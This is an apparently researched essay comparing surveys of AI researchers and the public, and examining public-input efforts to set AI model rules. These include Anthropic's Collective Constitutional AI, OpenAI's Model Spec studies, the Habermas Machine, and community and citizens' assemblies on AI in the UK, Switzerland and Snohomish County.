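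McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 2024 surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults for the Pew Research Center. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similar shares of the two groups were seriously concerned about AI giving inaccurate information (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and making biased decisions (55% of each). Most people in both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much.

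The Pew survey also suggests one reason the experts were more hopeful than the public. 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. People who work on AI may well be right that they will gain from it, but their own gains are little evidence of whether a truck driver will. 62% of the experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. But the public was more pessimistic about jobs in general, with 64% expecting losses compared with 39% of the experts.

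### Which researchers answered

Few of the researchers invited to take these surveys completed them. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Bao's response rate was about 8%.

A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues assume this happened to some extent, because people interested in such questions are more likely to answer them. Few of their respondents came from companies, since 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

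The UCL study compares researchers worldwide with the public of one country. The team also looked at researchers in the UK separately and found no substantial differences on the main issues, so nationality is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. However, the surveys were about a year apart, and researchers may have had a more technical idea of what "AI" meant.

Pew defined experts as U.S.-based authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics. Overall, 56% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The figure was 63% among men and 36% among women, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women and opinions within each sex had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. The shortage of women in AI therefore explains only a little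 of the gap.

A stricter definition of an expert can produce a very different panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of each other's views. All but three had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only two gave Africa as their region. Such a panel is well placed to rank risks but is a poor guide to how ordinary machine learning researchers weigh them against benefits.

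### How many researchers fear extinction

Two surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on the danger of extinction. In the UCL survey, 3% named it as their main worry. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had earlier surveyed 2,778 researchers, in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

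The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. AI Impacts asked for the probability of a specific event. The same researcher could see a 10% chance of extinction at some distant date and still worry most about fake videos because they are already influencing elections.

The surveys' results are closer when their questions are more alike. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The next four were manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses, control by authoritarian rulers, and economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals was not among the top five.

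O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future.

AI Impacts' own results partly support the objection, because the forecasts moved by decades when the wording changed, which makes them of limited use as dates. When the surveyed researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 17 years away. When they instead gave probabilities for fixed years, it was 34 years away. With both versions combined, the forecast was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation, although an occupation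 is more or less a collection of tasks.

Grace and colleagues found these wording effects by deliberately giving different wordings to random groups. They also warn that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The answers about extinction varied much less than the dates, with a median of 5% or 10% under every wording. The survey also reported respondents' uncertainty, with 64% giving some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

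The UCL question has a weakness too, because it records only a person's greatest worry. Its results also depend on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. "Existential risk" got 3.4%, but alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together, the five could come to as much as 12%, more than any single category.

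However, combining categories supports the other side of the argument even more. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam did most of this sorting by hand and acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement. Few respondents who wrote about misuse gave details, so it was often unclear who they thought would misuse AI, or how.

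The UCL survey is therefore good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about first, but poor evidence for Karanam's broader claim that they are not concerned about it. The AI Impacts survey shows that many considered extinction a real possibility, but not that they thought it should take priority over other problems. This distinction matters in the dispute between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, where each side can cite a survey that seems to show that the profession agrees with it.

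The wording of a survey question can also make one answer hard to reject. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing AGI. Few people would object to an acceptable profile, and members had to decide for themselves what was acceptable.

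### Who should be responsible and who should judge

Researchers' views on responsibility also vary with the question. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents thought that "the people who create AI systems" should be responsible for those systems' effects on the world. Bao's scientists were less willing to say that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed more (3.7) that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself and only its use matters. This may be because respondents took "people who create AI systems" to mean companies and "scientists" to mean themselves.

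An earlier survey shows that researchers and the public might disagree widely about who should judge. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the answers of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. In autumn 2019, they rated their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The researchers rated the United Nations 1.74, while the US public, who had answered similar questions in 2018, rated it 1.06. Researchers working in the United States rated the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public. Giving the decision to a "trusted institution" would therefore satisfy one group much more than the other.

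In Bao's survey, 76% of scientists thought citizens should have a say in developing AI regulations. But according to a summary of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the UCL survey, researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main decisions about research. They also tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's doubts about a technology to a lack of knowledge. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents likewise thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

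The deficit model fits the evidence poorly, since the public's worries are so close to the researchers'. Differences in knowledge could still explain some of the disagreement about benefits, because researchers may know of useful applications that the public doesn't. But the UCL report also found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, which would concentrate the debate on the subject where the two groups already agree most.

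*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a panel of US adults, surveyed from 2023 to 2025, viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. The scientists in Bao's study also strongly agreed that AI applications would have such consequences, averaging 4.3 out of 5.

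### What surveys found in 2026

The main surveys of researchers are more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A newer comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that 83% of the public and 46% of AI practitioners had a negative view of AI's present impact on society. For the longer term, the negative share was slightly lower among the public, at 77%, and higher among practitioners, at 51%.

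The 46% is far above the 9% of UCL respondents who said in 2024 that risks outweighed benefits. Researchers may have become more pessimistic, but the surveys reached different people and asked different questions, one about AI's impact so far and the other about its benefits and risks. Still, the new figures show that the contrast between hopeful researchers and a fearful public is too simple. One suggested explanation is that some practitioners who think AI is doing harm stay in the field to try to steer it.

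The results of recent public polls also depend on which answers are offered. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In a recent Pew survey, 37% chose the middle answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Still, all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

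The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) gave Australians no middle option. The share who said AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026. In the UK, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked about chatbots and found a more favourable response. 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. The same people's average rating of AI was 57 on a scale from 0 (more harms) to 100 (more benefits), which on its own would look like mild approval.

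Americans' fears resemble the ones researchers described in 2023 and 2024. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but respondents overall worried much more about people using it to harm others.

Researchers may have moved closer to the public on the speed of AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A month earlier, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that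 64% of US adults held that view. The two surveys of researchers asked different questions, so the size of any shift is uncertain.

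## AI companies ask the public what models should value, from 2023

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI began asking members of the public how a chatbot should behave. Both hoped to use the answers, whereas surveys about AI usually come with no promise to act on the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a short summary of its first attempt, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

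Anthropic could try this fairly easily because it already trained its Claude models on written rules, using a method it calls Constitutional AI. During training, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from a list, the "constitution". Training then makes answers of that kind more likely, so changing the list can change how the model behaves. This link between the list and the model's behavior appealed to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit looking for ways to give the public influence over AI, and it joined Anthropic in the experiment.

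### How 1,127 statements became a constitution

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) give the full account in a paper also called *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not allow them to match it by race. They also turned away people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people whom the technology may still affect.

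Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" People answered on Polis, an open-source platform best known for its use in Taiwan, where it helped the government decide how to regulate Uber. Polis shows short statements one at a time. People can agree, disagree or pass, and add statements for others to vote on. Huang and colleagues supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, and asked people to vote on 30 before adding their own.

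The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) The team then turned the statements into rules in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
2. They ranked these by how well people with different opinions agreed on them, using a formula from Polis.
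3. They took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The team had to use judgement at each step. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send messages, so the same proposal would be relevant to how they should behave. The limit of 95 ideas made the two constitutions easier to compare, but it also made the amount of public advice included depend on the length of the company's document.

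About half the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also described what the AI should do more often than Anthropic's did, which concentrated on what the AI should avoid.

### How Polis measures agreement

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the formula used in the second step. The software sorts people who vote alike into two to five opinion groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2). A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few early votes from pushing it to 0% or 100%. The software then multiplies the groups' estimates together.

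Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 800 | Agree in group of 200 | Total agreeing | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 760 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 820 | 761/802 × 61/202 ≈ 0.29 |
| Y | 560 (70%) | 150 (75%) | 710 | 561/802 × 151/202 ≈ 0.52 |

X wins a simple count, which reflects the idea that every person's vote should matter equally. Y wins under the Polis formula, which reflects the idea that a shared rule should be acceptable to each group, whatever its size. Choosing Y means that 110 fewer people get a rule they agree with, which Small and colleagues accept because they want to protect minorities from a "tyranny of the majority".

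Statements needed more than a simple majority to enter the collective constitution, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is not quite right to criticize it as a kind of majority rule. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723. With the experiment's two groups, a statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in each, or with nearly everyone in one group and about 72% of the other.

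A stronger objection is that the formula protects only minorities that vote as a bloc on many statements. If 2% of each group are blind, and all of them oppose a rule that everyone else supports, the score is still about 0.95. The actual participants supported a principle on accessibility, but the formula didn't guarantee that outcome.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, enough to be included, but 0.59 if there are five, which is too low. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, recalculated the groups for 112 Polis conversations from their final votes and found a different number of groups than the software had in 42 of them, usually more. This suggests that a different calculation could have produced a different constitution, though it doesn't make the original numbers wrong.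 The group sizes that Huang and colleagues report, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which is more than the number of participants, and others can check this in the data they published.

### Is the agreement real?

Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed with one another. The median gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a statement was 75 percentage points. They suggest that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides.

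However, Polis conversations usually produce a lot of agreement, whatever the subject. In the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. The software's design probably contributes. Under the formula it was meant to use in 2023, a statement that ten people had all supported was 121 times as likely to appear next as one that ten people had all opposed, if the two were otherwise alike.

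Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, nearly everyone might want an AI to be unbiased but still argue over whether a particular answer about abortion is biased.

When Anthropic announced the results, it gave examples of statements left out of the public constitution because the opinion groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. A definition of "beneficial" has to address that choice, but the public constitution does not. The team also gave the model no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

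Other ways of combining opinions might satisfy people more. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on a social choice method than by Polis's summary.

### Two models with different rules

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's.

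| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The ratings are Elo scores, as used in chess. The 22-point gap means people preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons. The gap was only just statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent.

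The two models differed most clearly on a test of social bias, where questions leave out the information needed to answer them and a biased model relies on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and its improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also answered some questions more directly. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions.

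Because everything else was the same, the constitution probably caused these differences. But the tests don't show whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow specific principles. In its own tests, models trained with Constitutional AI followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. If that applies here, the public constitution was at a disadvantage, since more than half of its principles described desirable behaviour.

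The experiment led to a small change in a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It otherwise kept its own constitution.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. It said the results would not be binding, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

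One of the winning teams, which wrote *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three deliberately divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants described the values behind their answers and judged which value was wiser in that situation. Afterwards, 89% felt the process had represented them well. This is better evidence than a Polis score of whether people accept a result, but participants knew the result would have no consequences.

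OpenAI then looked for ways to use public input in its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI released the first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) and presented it as a complement to its work on public input. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the February 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

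OpenAI described a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025). It made all three of Seth Baum's choices (standing, measurement and aggregation) differently from Anthropic. It recruited about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, rather than voting on general rules. To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the document.

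People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as broad support for its rules, but it also notes that it had already trained the model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

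OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by a model, and sent them for internal review. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report the main decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
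| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first |

The adopted change did not alter the rule much. The earlier text already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them, and the new text kept that condition. OpenAI postponed or refused the two changes that would have changed its models' behavior more.

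OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing the second proposal. Participants judged each answer separately, as individual users. Someone might like a political message tailored to them and still be worse off if every campaign could send such messages to millions of voters. The study didn't measure such effects, so it is poor evidence that the public would accept them.

### Keeping disagreement or removing it

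*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reported more of the responses from OpenAI's participants. For each prompt, participants had rated six prepared criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the data contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

They released the data in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to include Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

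The scoring method for the full version also affects whose opinions count. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rated a prepared criterion, its multiplier is 2. A criterion that a participant wrote has a multiplier of 1, because nobody else saw it. With the same average rating, the researchers' criterion therefore counts twice as much. This sensibly limits the influence of one person's odd idea, but it also favors whoever prepares the list.

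To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the order of the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they predict a group's average preference better than an individual's.

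### The Habermas Machine

None of these participants discussed the questions with each other. Huang and colleagues thought discussion might have produced a more considered public view. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), which Anthropic researchers helped write, had already examined adding language models to Polis. It warned that the results were worse because the models could read only a limited amount of text at once.

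Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a different approach. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, which they named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought fair discussion could lead people to agreement. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose one. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticism to revise it.

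In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together. Successful statements included points from people who disagreed as well as the majority's position. Results were similar in a sample chosen to represent the UK population.

A preference of 56% is modest, but a machine that does about as well as a human mediator could serve far more groups. Unlike in Polis, the AI writes the words that people agree on, so its wording could influence the result. The method also doesn't check whether the opinions it combines are factually correct. The questions were about British public policy, so the study tested a way of reaching agreement and gave participants no say over Google's models.

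### Who approved the rules in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the values and character it wants Claude to have. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not describe a new public vote.

OpenAI described how it revises its Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and its studies of public opinion. Changes also come from problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

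OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. In 2025 OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a public suggestion if it would change a rule with higher authority, so the public can influence a model's usual tone more easily than the limits on what it may do.

OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. Under its Model Spec, a model should help a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, without asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that if a model refused instructions whenever it thought society would suffer, the company would be judging morality for everyone. That concern is serious, but the company still makes such judgements when it writes the hard rules.

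### Consultation without control

Researchers had criticised this kind of participation before either company tried it. Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's contributions to make a project look fair without giving those people any power. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, distinguishes including people from letting them take part in decisions. One of its examples is a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings to build speech technology and kept control of the data.

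Later studies suggest that power of this kind is rare. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research articles and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They placed projects on a scale that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the system, and found that most projects only consulted people. For *Going Public*, Groves and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts, who thought participation helped make AI "societally beneficial" but said it was expensive and that companies had little incentive to be open about it. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation gave people no power to make decisions.

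In both Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's study, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could say that a chatbot should be respectful, but not whether the company should release it, what it should cost or who should share the profits. Huang and colleagues accept that their method does not cover how a company is run, and worry that it could distract people from that subject.

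OpenAI replies that its study was an early experiment, and that reviewers have to consider risks the participants never saw. This justifies further review, but not necessarily by employees alone. A second group of citizens could have examined the proposal on tailored political content with more time and expert advice. OpenAI says it needs more deliberation and outside expertise before it makes larger changes.

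A more modest demand is that organisations show what difference the public made. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, asks public agencies and school boards to give people time to question an AI contract, then explain which concerns changed it. Daly has an interest in the argument, as he or she runs a project that develops decentralised alternatives. The test would also suit AI companies. OpenAI partly met it in 2025 by publishing what it had adopted and rejected, with reasons, but it did not show participants the final wording, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood them.

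## Communities and citizens' assemblies define public good, from 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for rules on how their existing chatbots should behave. Since 2024, researchers, charities and a few governments have instead organised discussions in which participants talk about what would be good for them and their neighbours, usually over several days, before anyone asks them to approve a particular system.

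### Asking about good before asking about AI

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes how 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, in south London, worked out what "public good" meant to them before discussing how AI related to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, organised the project and wanted to reach people who are not normally consulted.

The institute worked with six "community researchers", two from each place, who had experience in fields such as social care, journalism and environmental campaigning. They looked for participants through charities, cafés, libraries and local events, and helped choose them from 94 applicants. They designed the workshops with the institute's staff and helped interpret the results. About a quarter of the participants described themselves as disabled, and a third had experienced poverty.

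The project had five stages:

1. In late November 2024, each group met in person to discuss what makes a society good. People made collages and imagined the headlines that would announce such a society.
2. In December, all three groups joined three online sessions on what AI is, how it works and who governs it.
3. In mid-December, each group met again to connect the two subjects, often by playing the people who would have to decide whether to use AI.
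4. In January 2025, the institute's staff and the community researchers analysed the results together.
5. In March, participants commented on the draft findings in a 90-minute online meeting.

This order let people describe a good life without AI in it and then ask whether AI would help. The process still wasn't neutral, because the online sessions taught four core ideas that were all warnings: AI isn't artificial, isn't like a human, isn't always right and isn't neutral. None concerns what AI does well. As part of the second idea, participants were told that developers build AI for specific tasks and that it can't apply knowledge to new situations as people can. That was already a doubtful description of chatbots in 2024 and is less accurate now.

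### Growth as one part of public good

Participants described public good as secure housing, clean air, freedom from fear, good relationships and a doctor's appointment when they needed one. They accepted that AI mattered to the British economy, but saw economic growth as only one part of public good. They also doubted that a programme would produce public good if it started with AI as the solution and then looked at social problems through it.

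O'Keeffe reports that they understood public good as "wholly good", which rules out harming some people because a majority gains. The diagnostic tool in the first section fails that standard because country patients get worse care, while the nurses meet it. But almost any new road or tax leaves somebody worse off, so a government that applied the standard strictly could do very little.

British ministers use the phrase "public good" differently. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan and promised to "harness the power of AI for the public good". That wording puts AI first and the public good second, an order the participants distrusted. The technology secretary also told Parliament that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". That view is close to the deficit model that the UCL team found among AI researchers.

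Some participants distrusted the institutions that would use AI, so more information about the technology might not reassure them. In Brixton, where people wait a long time for mental health care, the group decided unanimously that AI should not diagnose mental illness. In Belfast, a man seeking asylum was scared that the Home Office would use AI on applications like his.

O'Keeffe compares 47 people's conversations with ministers' published words and concludes that the participants saw AI and public good very differently from policymakers. But no ministers did the same exercise. If they had also spent a day making collages about a good society, they might have ranked growth well below family and clean air too.

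Participants also supported some uses of AI. Some people with dyslexia or ADHD said that with AI, emails that used to take them a day now took minutes. Many participants wanted AI to help detect cancer. A Southampton group role-playing as care home managers chose to use AI for medicine records and ordering supplies, but only if it gave staff more time with residents, which a care home could check by timing its staff.

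The institute's staff combined the views from the three places into four expectations:

- **Pro-social and equitable:** AI should support people's needs and talents, and companies that profit from it should contribute to public infrastructure.
- **Relational and ethical:** AI should serve human and community needs, and workers should share the gains, for example through shorter hours.
- **Future-focused and ambitious:** developers should aim at problems such as disease, poverty and climate change, and consider future generations.
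- **Responsibly deployed:** organisations should use AI only where it is necessary and effective.

Participants suggested changes to a draft of the list but never voted on it, so it is the researchers' summary, not a formal agreement. It also leaves open a conflict between participants' wish for AI to help with climate change and their red line against serious environmental damage from data centres. O'Keeffe reports that they wanted much better evidence about this trade-off than the project could give them.

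### What 47 people can establish

A small random group is much better at revealing which views exist than at measuring how common they are. If one person in ten holds a view, a random group of 47 will include at least one such person more than 99% of the time. But if half the population holds a view, the share in a group that size could easily be from 36% to 64%.

These 47 people were not a random group, and O'Keeffe does not present them as representative. Recruitment through charities and community networks probably affected the main result, because people committed to helping others are likely to define public good in terms of community. O'Keeffe found that commitment among participants in all three places, and nearly half the Belfast group had connections with charities that help refugees and migrants.

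Discussion can reveal conditions that a survey misses. In a national survey, 91% of people in the UK and 88% in Northern Ireland saw benefits in police use of facial recognition. But when a group in Belfast had to decide whether their own police should use it in public places, they said not yet, because they did not trust the existing system of police oversight. Both results can be right, because someone can think a technology is useful and still not want a particular police force to have it.

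The differences between places are harder to interpret. The Brixton group said AI should not make art, while some Southampton musicians already used it in their work. This contrast could reflect the character of the two places, or just which artists happened to be in each group of about sixteen.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly deals with the recruitment problem by choosing people by lot. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines it as a group of members of the public, randomly sampled to reflect the make-up of the population, who explore an issue and recommend policies. Members usually hear evidence from experts, discuss it in small groups, then write and approve their recommendations.

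Selection for citizens' assemblies is only partly random, because people can refuse to take part. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers, EPFL (a technical university in Lausanne) and the University of Geneva, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, volunteered for all four days.

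Volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a degree, and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw that gave under-represented groups a better chance of selection. About 15 of the 87 volunteers with degrees took part (17%), compared with 25 of the 90 without (28%). A weighted draw can only correct for traits the organisers have measured, so it couldn't correct for volunteers' greater willingness to spend two weekends discussing AI.

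The 40 members chose five issues themselves and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, help for people changing careers and long-term funding for research. They also wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use AI. The research proposal would suit the organiser, an EPFL centre that does AI research. There is no sign that EPFL steered the members towards it, but an organiser with no stake in the proposals would not have raised this concern.

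### The assembly in Snohomish County

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, near Seattle, became the largest place in the United States to hold a citizens' assembly, with more than 870,000 residents. The assembly came after local journalists reported that city employees in the region were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters and selected 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the number who deliberated at 40, but that seems to be the number selected.

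Five foundations supported the project. Members received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington's minimum wage. Stipends for the 29 members who finished would come to $14,500, and the organisers also paid for the letters, staff and childcare.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway at the meetings. They then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some members were surprised, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

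A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. Those that passed included requiring humans to make all final decisions and having the county tell residents when they were dealing with AI. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the number needed. The final report still listed the proposal as having "broad support".

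The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only if, after considering the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability, "the tool is the best solution". An official who follows it has to compare AI with the alternatives. In the first section's example, the table would again include the nurses. The recommendation is also close to the British participants' demand that organisations use AI only where necessary. It does not settle who judges what is best, but members also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

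Two councillors had sponsored a resolution supporting the assembly, and council members told KNKX they would consider making the recommendations law. The council received the final report on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. New America's announcement of a November event with both councillors mentions the 35 recommendations but no resulting law, which is only weak evidence that the council had not acted.

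### A law after an assembly in Taiwan

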